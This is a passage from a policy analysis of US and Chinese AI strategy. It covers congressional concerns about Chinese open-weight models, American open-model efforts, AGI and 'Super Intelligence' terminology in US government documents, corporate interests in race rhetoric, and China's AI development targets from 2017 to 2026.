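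On 20 November, the House Homeland Security and China committees published the results of a seven-month joint investigation. The press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". Lutnick had earlier used the word "addicted" to describe the effect American chips would have on Chinese developers. In both statements, the market prize is the other country's dependence on one's own technology.

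In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies the committees studied (Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding-tool maker Anysphere) used the models for tasks such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. The chairmen say that replacing a model can take months, but replacing Huawei's equipment took years, and a company can keep running a downloaded model even if its Chinese developer stops publishing new ones. Their claim that an adapted and renamed model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower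 is more convincing.

The chairmen also argue that China is no longer safely six months behind in cyber operations. They cite an American laboratory's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The chairmen also describe an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The danger is real, but banning American companies from using DeepSeek would not have protected those banks.

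### American open models

In both episodes, some officials responded by calling for better American open models. The 2025 Action Plan had already encouraged their development, and in August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million to help the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, build fully open models for scientists. Nvidia added $77 million. At $30,000 a chip, the government's share would buy 2,500 advanced chips, enough to build useful research models but far too few to compete with Moonshot at the frontier.

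Calls for American open models grew after K3. Cotton wanted to "actively nurture an open AI ecosystem". He also wanted to extend the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban to more Chinese models and to all federal contractors, partly to create demand for American models. Senator Jim Banks asked for incentives for companies to develop open-weight models (giga.law, *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*). In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Later that month, Bessent told Congress that more American open-source AI was key to countering China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

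Little money had followed by the autumn. In August the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In November the House committees still found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers wanted. According to 何, the chairmen asked the government to give American open-weight developers access to national computing resources and to buy their products.

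CAISI's download counts are the best sign that American open models could win users. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10 percent as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and under 5 percent as many as OpenAI's free model, gpt-oss. In its first month, gpt-oss therefore drew more than twice as many downloads as R1, which had shaken the stock market. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since one company may download a model many times and another may download it once and serve millions of people. In October 2026, however, the three most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, were all Chinese.

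American policy may also have helped these models. In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) argued that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese models. The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 in June had shown companies the risk of relying on a closed American model.

### The opposite lesson

Few people in government concluded that racing to build the best model is less worthwhile when free models are nearly as good. Sacks came closest. In 2025 he argued that the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance, which would leave little reward for being first. After K3's release, when he was an outside adviser, he wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI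 oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

But Sacks still wanted the United States to win, and he measured victory by how much of the world used American technology. By that measure, a good free Chinese model makes winning harder but no less worthwhile. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies took a similar position in a joint letter that July, writing that American leadership "will be judged not by one frontier AI model" but by how widely AI spreads through the economy (Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and cloud services that free models run on, so they gain from the policy they recommend.

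Neither episode made officials noticeably less anxious to win. Most kept defending the capability lead, and after K3 many also wanted to compete for the users of free models. The failed proposals to restrict Chinese models could mean that some officials thought free models destroyed the value of American ones, but the proposals also make sense as security measures.

Two episodes under one administration don't support a stronger conclusion, partly because the models that caused alarm were both open and Chinese. A free French model as good as Kimi K3 would cut into American laboratories' revenue just as much, without the worries about Beijing. Washington's reaction to such a model would show how much of the alarm was about openness, but nobody in Europe has released one.

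## General AI and superintelligence in US government documents

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended that the United States race to build general AI. Neither Biden nor Trump adopted that goal in the main documents they published on AI, and Trump's AI Action Plan does not mention general AI. But some of Biden's officials expected general AI soon and wanted America to have it first. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence", which can make ordinary technology policy look like a race to build something smarter than people.

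### The 2024 memorandum

Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, three months before he left office. Such a memorandum is an instruction to federal departments, and much of this one concerned how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. He warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it moved too slowly.

The memorandum does not use the term AGI. Its main term is "frontier AI model", a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, as judged by public benchmarks or similar tests. The best models of any year meet this definition, so a country could lead for decades without reaching an endpoint. AGI, by contrast, would be a fixed point that one country could reach first.

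Biden left companies to build frontier models. The government would help by bringing in foreign experts, speeding up permits for data centres and protecting the companies' secrets from spies. He also gave the White House's chief economic adviser 180 days to assess the competitive advantage of American AI companies and what might threaten it. Such an assessment is a way to measure a lead, though Biden did not specify how large it should be.

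AI that builds other AI, which the argument for a single winner depends on, appears in the memorandum as a danger. Biden told the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could automate the development of other models with such abilities. Biden did not ask any agency to pursue automated AI development for the United States, but the memorandum has a classified annex, so the public text is only partial evidence of what he wanted.

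### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report less than a month later. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the commission's twelve members, who put AGI first among their 32 recommendations. They wanted Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which they described as AI that "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

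The commission proposed two ways of doing this. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Secretary would also assign a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence supplies, to goods that AI companies need. A factory that receives a DX order for transformers, for example, must fill it before its other orders.

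The commission's plan differs a good deal from the Manhattan Project, in which the government owned the laboratories, the factories and the bomb. Private companies would do the work, and it's unclear who would control the result. Federal money might also matter less than it did then. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or some tens of billions today, whereas American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. A priority claim on scarce chips and electrical equipment might therefore help a company more than a federal contract.

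The commission came closer than any other US government body to defining the prize as general AI. It also set a clear test for winning, since a country either has such a system or doesn't, although people would argue about whether a given model qualified. But the recommendation did not address open-weight models. If open models followed a few months behind an American AGI, the programme would have given the US a lead of a few months, and the commission did not explain why that would be enough.

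Congress did not create the programme, but Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who had promoted the idea, became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration.

### The Genesis Mission

A year later, on 24 November 2025, Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that describes America as being in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. It uses the same comparison, calling for an effort as urgent and ambitious as the Manhattan Project, but its aim is to use AI to speed up science.

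The Energy Department would build what Trump called the American Science and Security Platform. It would combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, the government's large scientific datasets, and AI models trained for particular sciences. Some of the work would take place in automated laboratories, where an AI system could propose an experiment, have robots run it, and use the result to choose the next one.

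The Genesis Mission order has firmer deadlines than the Action Plan. The Energy Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear fusion, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. The department must then report each year on the results. The department could meet all these requirements with systems far short of general AI, such as a model that only predicts how plasma will behave in a fusion reactor.

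The prize here is mainly adoption by scientists. Both countries can gain from a new battery material, especially if the researchers publish their findings. Leading would still have some value, because the first country to find the material might patent it or use it in weapons, and the Energy Department also runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear warheads.

Semiconductors are one of the Genesis Mission's priority fields, and work on them could contribute to a race for general AI. Better chips would make it possible to train better models, which might then help to design still better chips. But a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, so this cycle would be much slower than one in which AI improves its own software. Trump did not give this cycle as a reason for the programme.

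The order left the Energy Department to write policies on ownership and licensing. It did not settle whether outsiders could download the scientific models, even though a free model of protein behaviour could help laboratories anywhere, including in China.

### Renaming AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Under the order, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

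Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump then held a poll on his social network, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order mentions no other consultation. Six technology leaders also signed the order, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

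The name is a problem because it was already in use. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it "an existing term of art". Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and Meta had named a research division after it in 2025. But the order uses SI for everything that federal law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which includes spam filters. The same definition appears in the Federal Register text of Trump's January 2025 order on "global AI dominance".

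That same week, on 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI. The bill also covers any AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

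The official terms therefore cover very different systems:

| Term and document | A spam filter | The best models of late 2026 | AI that beats the best people at every mental task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI model, 2024 memorandum | No | Yes | Yes |
| AGI, commission's 2024 report | No | No | Yes |
| Super Intelligence, September 2026 order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial superintelligence, Sanders–Casar bill | No | Arguable | Yes |

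The third row would change if Congress adopted a new definition. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one and to consider whether it should replace the legal definition of AI. The press had not reported a proposal by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. A definition based on ability would be a much bigger change than the new name because it would specify which systems count as SI, and the government could then aim to reach SI first.

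Kratsios's other statements give little sign that he has such a goal. According to Wiley's summary of his 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, he presented SI as an opportunity for economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness. He also promoted American SI technology and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. He could have made the same points about AI a year earlier.

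### A race for SI

The White House's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." If "Super Intelligence" had the meaning researchers give it, this would be the clearest statement of a superintelligence race that any government has made.

The text below it describes the market prize instead: whoever builds "the largest SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security rewards. The introduction to the 2025 Action Plan contains almost the same sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI". The initiatives on the site are also familiar, and include the Genesis Mission, faster permits for data centres, exports of the American technology stack, and a competition for schoolchildren called the Presidential SI Challenge.

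The site also quotes Trump as saying that the United States "is the Leader in SI". A country can lead in a technology it already has, such as AI in general, but it would be odd to claim the lead in a superintelligence that nobody had built.

The new vocabulary also appears in security policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in early October Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new group that includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests an interest in secrets, cyber operations or foreign AI projects. But the group's name isn't evidence that it will pursue superintelligence, because by then federal officials were supposed to use "Super Intelligence" for any kind of AI.

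Renaming AI makes American aims harder to work out. Before September 2026, a mention of superintelligence in a federal document would have been a strong sign that officials were thinking about AI beyond human ability. Now readers can infer almost nothing from the word, and officials would need another name for such AI if they made it a goal.

### Whether Biden officials wanted AGI first

An aim can shape policy without appearing in a published document. Transformer argues that the prospect of AGI partly drove the Biden administration's chip controls. It says three ideas spread among officials after ChatGPT's release in November 2022: AGI would arrive soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. If all three are true, slowing China down by even a year could decide which country gains that advantage.

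Some of the people involved had thought about advanced AI long before that. Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford University, later worked in the White House, as did Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Wired traced much of the work on the 2022 controls to this group. Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that systems fitting the description of AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. He also thought they would bring great economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and that America had to keep its lead.

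Buchanan's interview is better evidence than most of the reporting, because he described his own beliefs on the record. Axios reported in January 2025 that its conversations with unnamed senior Biden officials all came back to China, and that the aim was to stop it from "beating us to the AI punch". That phrase could refer to AGI, but it could equally refer to better drones or a larger market share.

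The first chip controls came out a month before ChatGPT, so the worries about AGI that followed its release can't have caused them. Officials may already have expected AGI, but the military reasons that BIS gave in 2022 would have been enough to justify the rules. The January 2025 rule that tried to keep frontier training in trusted countries is easier to explain as part of a race to AGI.

At least some influential officials held this belief, and it probably made the later controls stricter. There is less evidence that the Biden administration as a whole was racing to AGI. The administration did not fund a national project to build AGI, and its main memorandum on AI treated automated AI development as a risk to test for.

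In 2025 several of Trump's advisers rejected the premise that the AI race is a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan called the notion that AGI was close a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". Transformer points out that without this premise, the case for keeping chips from China is much weaker. The administration's later approval of H200 sales is consistent with the advisers' view, because a government that expected the first AGI to decide the race would be unlikely to sell its rival hundreds of thousands of chips for a quarter of the revenue.

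Some officials may well have changed their minds about AGI since Krishnan's remark, though no strategy document reflects such a change. Models have improved greatly since 2025, and in June 2026 the government was worried enough about two of them to force their withdrawal.

### What companies gain from a race

Another explanation for the talk of a race is that it benefits technology companies. In 2018 the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. When California considered a bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice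 on Trump's Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Defence contractors had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's second inauguration, he published a newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

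Transformer also describes companies using the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tight controls on chips because China could overtake the United States if it built "powerful AI" first. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which sells access to closed frontier models, and Nvidia, which sells chips, have each described the prize as something their own product would win.

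This pattern doesn't prove that either company is insincere. People who expect AI to be decisive have a good reason to start an AI company, so their beliefs would match their financial interests even if the beliefs came first. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI, then started an investment fund that bets on the chips and power plants such a race would need. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, so the idea was profitable for him, but he was also willing to bet on it.

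Many officials had less to gain. Matheny's research on human survival was not a sales pitch, and Open Philanthropy, which supported two of the research centres behind Biden's policy, gives money to reduce catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also had financial ties to the industry, having once granted OpenAI $30 million. It is the main funder of Transformer, which concedes that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Officials could also recognise a sales pitch, as when an intelligence official dismissed Altman's story of a Chinese AGI project.

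Lobbying probably affected which policies officials used the race to justify more than whether they believed in a race. The Biden administration treated rivalry with China as a reason to restrict chip exports and examine new models. The Trump administration, whose advisers included former executives and investors from other parts of the industry, treated it as a reason to remove regulations and sell more abroad. The prize thus shifted from developing the most advanced AI towards gaining market share.

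At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that the Action Plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. The term "Super Intelligence" could make that worse. Chinese researchers use its natural translation, 超级智能, for AI beyond human ability, so an official in Beijing could mistake an American export programme for a bid to build such AI. Direct talks could clear up such a misunderstanding. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the two governments were considering official discussions on AI, which Bessent would lead for the United States. He had recently written that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

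## China's development plans from 2017 to 2026

China has attached dates and figures to its AI goals since 2017, which the US AI Action Plan does not do. The State Council issued a long-term AI plan in July 2017 and added "AI Plus", a policy on using AI throughout the economy and society, in August 2025. In March 2026 the legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the whole economy until 2030. Most of the figures concern how large an industry should be or how widely people should use AI, and none concerns how good China's best model should be.

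### World leadership by 2030

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called AI "a new focus of international competition". It said that the major developed countries were using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and that China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". One of the plan's stated purposes was to build a "first-mover advantage".

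China also had domestic reasons to develop AI, as its economic growth was slowing and its population was ageing. The State Council wanted AI to become "a new engine of economic development" and to improve schools, hospitals, courts and city services, all of which China could achieve without overtaking other countries.

The targets have three deadlines:

| Deadline | Position in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
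|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

This means the core industry would grow about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 percent a year after that. The figure for related industries is much less precise, because a carmaker that uses AI to inspect its paintwork might contribute all of its sales to the total or none of them.

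The industry targets are poor measures of leadership because they are fixed amounts. China could reach 1 trillion yuan while falling further behind the United States. The 2025 target for China's whole core AI industry was about $57 billion, at seven yuan to the dollar. By 2026, Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion.

The leadership goal has no figure, and its wording is ambiguous. Chinese has no articles, and 主要, the adjective translated as "primary", can also mean "major", so the goal could require China to come first or only to be one of the main centres. The State Council noted in 2017 that China already ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents. It also listed what China lacked, including original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and enough top researchers. It did not choose any of these as the test for 2030. In December 2017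 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) added an action plan with some concrete metrics, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, but that plan ended in 2020.

### Xi on self-reliance and application

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, told the meeting that China must be self-reliant in AI and "strongly oriented toward applications", according to the readout from the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

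Self-reliance meant mainly high-end chips and basic software. Xi wanted hardware and software that were "autonomously controllable", which in practice means that no foreign government can cut off the supply. American chip controls had given China a reason to want this since 2022. He said China's strengths in applying AI were its plentiful data, unmatched range of industries, many uses for AI, and huge market.

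Xi also spoke of winning, without saying what would count as having won. In the English translation of the readout, he wants China to "win superiority in the field of AI", while the subheading in the state newspaper China Daily has the milder "competitive edge" (Cao (2025), in *Xi urges sound AI advancement*). Only "superiority" suggests dominance, so neither wording is strong evidence of what he meant. He said that winning required breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, so he was not proposing that China use AI widely and leave the research to others.

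### The AI Plus targets

Four months later, the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). This set of "opinions" covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation, which includes sharing open-source AI. The proposals include AI models for scientific research, farm robots, virtual teachers, health assistants, and disaster warning systems.

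The State Council wants AI to be broadly integrated with all six fields by 2027, and it wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) to exceed 70 percent. Its targets for 2030 are a rate above 90 percent and an "intelligent economy" that is a major source of growth. It wants China to have "fully entered" the stage of an intelligent economy and society by 2035.

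These goals do not include becoming the world's main AI innovation centre, although 2030 was the deadline for that too. There is still a hint of a race, since the State Council wants China to "take the lead" in integrating AI with the six fields. The Chinese word, 率先, could mean integrating AI with them before other countries do, in which case China is competing to be first at using AI. It could also mean integrating AI with these fields before any other fields.

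The government has since given the idea higher priority. In 2026, the premier's annual report to the legislature proposed "a new form of the intelligent economy" for the first time, according to People's Daily's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026).

### What "penetration" might measure

The Opinions do not define the penetration rate. In the Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the target covers smart devices, agents "and other applications", but the English version omits the last phrase. It also uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, although the Chinese term is the same for both.

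Officials could measure the 70 percent target as the share of people, households or companies that own an AI device, or as the share of all devices that have AI. The trade newspaper China Electronics News (2025) gives internet-connected cars, AI phones and smart home equipment as examples of the devices. The results can differ greatly depending on the measure. Suppose people keep a phone for four years and every phone sold from January 2026 has AI. At the end of 2027, AI phones would make up all sales but only half of the phones in use, so China would pass the target only if officials counted sales. Neither measure would show whether anyone used the AI.

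Several published figures come close to what the State Council might mean. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), an official body, surveys generative AI use, and Xinhua reports its results in *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) and *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports AI app data from the research company QuestMobile. In Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, gives a rate for "key industries".

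| What the figure counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI users as a share of the population | June 2025 | 36.5% |
| The same | December 2025 | 42.8% |
| Generative AI users as a share of internet users | December 2025 | 54% (602 million of 1.125 billion) |
| Monthly users of AI-native apps as a share of the population | May 2026 | About 35% (499 million people) |
| Penetration of AI in key industries | Reported December 2026 | Over 80% |

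The government does not appear to have published a progress report on the 70 percent target. QuestMobile leaves out the AI that manufacturers build into their devices, which is close to what the State Council named. The NDRC's figure appears to show that the target was met a year early, but Xinhua does not explain what the figure counts. If it counts a steelworks that uses AI only in one camera to check for cracks, the rate could reach 80 percent even with very light use.

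Whether China meets the target could depend on whether users are counted as a share of the population or of internet users. CNNIC's rate rose by about 19 percentage points in the first half of 2025 but by only 6.3 in the second. If it kept rising by 6.3 points every six months, it would reach 68 percent of the population at the end of 2027, just short of the target. That number of people would equal about 85 percent of today's internet users.

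Local governments have copied the State Council's target rate without settling what it counts. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026) aims for a rate above 90 percent by 2030 and for core "intelligent economy" industries worth more than 250 billion yuan. It refers to "AI devices", which might be a narrower category than the State Council's "smart devices". If each city counts differently, their combined results will be a poor measure of the national rate.

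A target this vague can still tell officials which way to push. It is much less useful for finding out whether they succeeded.

### A sector plan with countable targets

Ministries have turned AI Plus into plans for individual industries, with targets that are easier to check. MIIT and seven other government bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which sets targets for 2027. By then, manufacturers should be making deep use of three to five general-purpose large models. China should also have 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical uses of AI that other factories can copy, and 1,000 companies that serve as examples for others.

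The plan covers the whole life of a product. AI would help engineers design a part, test it in simulation, schedule its production and predict when the machine that makes it will break down. Experts would visit factories to match them with AI suppliers, and local governments could give companies vouchers for computing power and models.

With a list, 1,000 agents would be easy to count, but the count would not measure whether they made factories more productive. A ministry under pressure could reach the target with agents that hardly anybody uses. A target for output per worker or for defects would be more informative, though it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from AI.

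Beyond adoption, MIIT wants two or three Chinese companies to dominate "ecosystems" with global influence, which is a version of the market prize. It also wants a "secure and reliable" supply of key AI technologies by 2027, including high-end chips for training models, but doesn't specify what share Chinese companies should make. By then, it wants China's AI industry to rank "among the highest in the world" in scale and in what it can do for other industries, which doesn't necessarily mean first place.

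A similar plan for the software industry followed in September 2026. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) describes the plan's aim as reshaping the industry's competitiveness. By 2028, the plan aims for more than 20,000 large software companies to have AI development platforms and for China to have 100 flagship agent applications, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

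### The 15th Five-Year Plan

AI has a much larger place in China's new five-year plan than in the last one. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of China specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

Yet none of the plan's 20 main indicators is about AI. They are listed in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform. The closest is the value added by the core industries of the digital economy, which is meant to rise from 10.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. In an economy of 140 trillion yuan, that increase is worth 2.8 trillion yuan a year. China Daily put the whole AI industry at just over 700 billion yuan in 2024, so whether China meets the target will depend largely on factors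 other than AI.

The planners also classify their indicators as "binding" or "anticipatory". The targets for grain, energy and air quality are binding. The three innovation targets, for research spending, patents and the digital economy, are anticipatory, so they are closer to forecasts than to obligations.

The text on AI has two main parts. One repeats the AI Plus programme, again with six fields, and calls on China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". The other covers chips, computing power and research. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and other technologies. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) translates the first phrase as "extraordinary measures" and describes the measures as part of a bid for global leadership. The planners also want new model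 architectures, better algorithms and more efficient training, and briefly mention general AI.

The plan commits the government to feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, but not to building them. Many of its other measures on computing power aim to make better use of existing chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, identifies three: a national network would send work to data centres with spare capacity, the central government would stop local officials from building data centres that nobody needs, and more organisations would move to public clouds. About 28 percent of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud by one state-backed estimate, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Schaefer sees these measures as a response to American chip controls.

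The plan sets no numerical target for self-reliance, but financial incentives support it. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the same forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for Chinese products in government purchasing. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50 percent less for electricity.

The table compares what the four documents measure:

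| | 2017 plan | AI Plus, 2025 | AI + Manufacturing, January 2026 | Five-Year Plan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | No figure | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | 1,000 agents and 500 typical uses by 2027 | No figure |
| Industry size | Over 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | "Growing rapidly" by 2027 | Among the highest in the world by 2027 | Digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 |
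| Self-reliance | No figure | No figure | "Secure and reliable" supply by 2027 | No figure |
| Model capability | World-leading by 2030, with no test | Better evaluation, no target | Official rankings of models, no target | Better evaluation, no target |

As the last row shows, officials plan to measure how good Chinese models are, and MIIT wants to publish the results regularly, but nobody has set a rank or score that the models should reach.

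### Progress by late 2026

China seems to have easily beaten the 2017 targets for industry size. China Daily reports a total of 700 billion yuan for 2024, well above the 400 billion targeted for 2025, and growth of more than 20 percent a year. At 20 percent, the industry would pass the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan during 2026. This comparison assumes that "AI industry" in today's statistics means the same as "core industry" in the State Council's 2017 plan, which was written before large language models existed. If today's figures cover more companies, the broader definition explains some of the success.

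The 2025 goal of leading the world in *some* technologies and applications was modest, and China's open models alone probably meet it. Leading overall by 2030 is much harder. Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best public American models in December 2026. With a gap that small, China could take the lead within four years, but only if American laboratories slow down or Chinese ones speed up.

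Progress on chips looks slowest. The State Council listed high-end chips as a weakness in 2017, Xi did so again in 2025, and the new five-year plan still calls for breakthroughs.

Most of the evidence on AI Plus is about activity rather than results. China has set up more than 30 national bases where companies can try out AI applications, according to Xinhua. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that NDRC officials promised at a November news conference to extend AI Plus across more industries by 2030. Their priorities include mining, work at heights and disaster response, where machines could take over dangerous jobs. It is too early to judge the targets for 2027, even the measurable ones.

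### Adoption or the frontier

Many specialists conclude that China wants to adopt AI rather than lead at the frontier. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers focus more on efficient models, adoption and putting AI into physical machines than on a race to AGI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* contrasts American spending on frontier AI with narrower Chinese investments in manufacturing and consumer products. The numerical targets in China's plans support this reading, since those for AI itself concern its use or the size of the industry.

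The evidence that China aims to build the most advanced AI includes the 2017 leadership goal, Xi's talk of winning, and support for chips, large computing clusters and basic research. The support is weaker evidence because much of it would also help adoption. Factories need chips to run even modest models, and a government that fears losing access to foreign chips will want domestic ones whether or not it hopes to train the world's best model.

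Very large clusters are stronger evidence, because training a frontier model usually takes a huge number of chips working closely together, whereas a company can serve its customers from many separate data centres. In the AI Plus Opinions, the State Council asked for faster breakthroughs in the technology for very large clusters. But a feasibility study is a small commitment compared with the $650 billion that, by Chan's figures, four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

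The lack of a capability target in China's plans is weaker evidence than it seems that Beijing defines the prize as adoption. Beijing can get more schools and factories to use AI, but it cannot control how good the next American model will be. A promise to have the best model would also be easy to check and embarrassing to miss. Chan attributes China's approach partly to its limited access to computing power and capital. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise cites constraints on the industry, along with the government's priorities. If the constraints matter most, Chinese officials might openly aim to build the most advanced models once they had enough chips.

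In 2026, the United States approved large sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but Beijing held many of them back. The chips would have helped Chinese laboratories train better models and Chinese companies use more AI, so a government that put either aim first had good reason to let them in quickly. The delay suggests that officials would accept slower progress on both to build up a domestic chip industry, though they may also have been bargaining with Washington. In a June 2026 discussion, Brookings similarly concluded that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to "double down" on a self-reliant supply chain.

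Self-reliance is closer to insurance than to a prize, since a country can make its own chips without leading in anything. If those chips are adequate, the country can follow the leader and still win the adoption prize, because the leader cannot cut off its supply.

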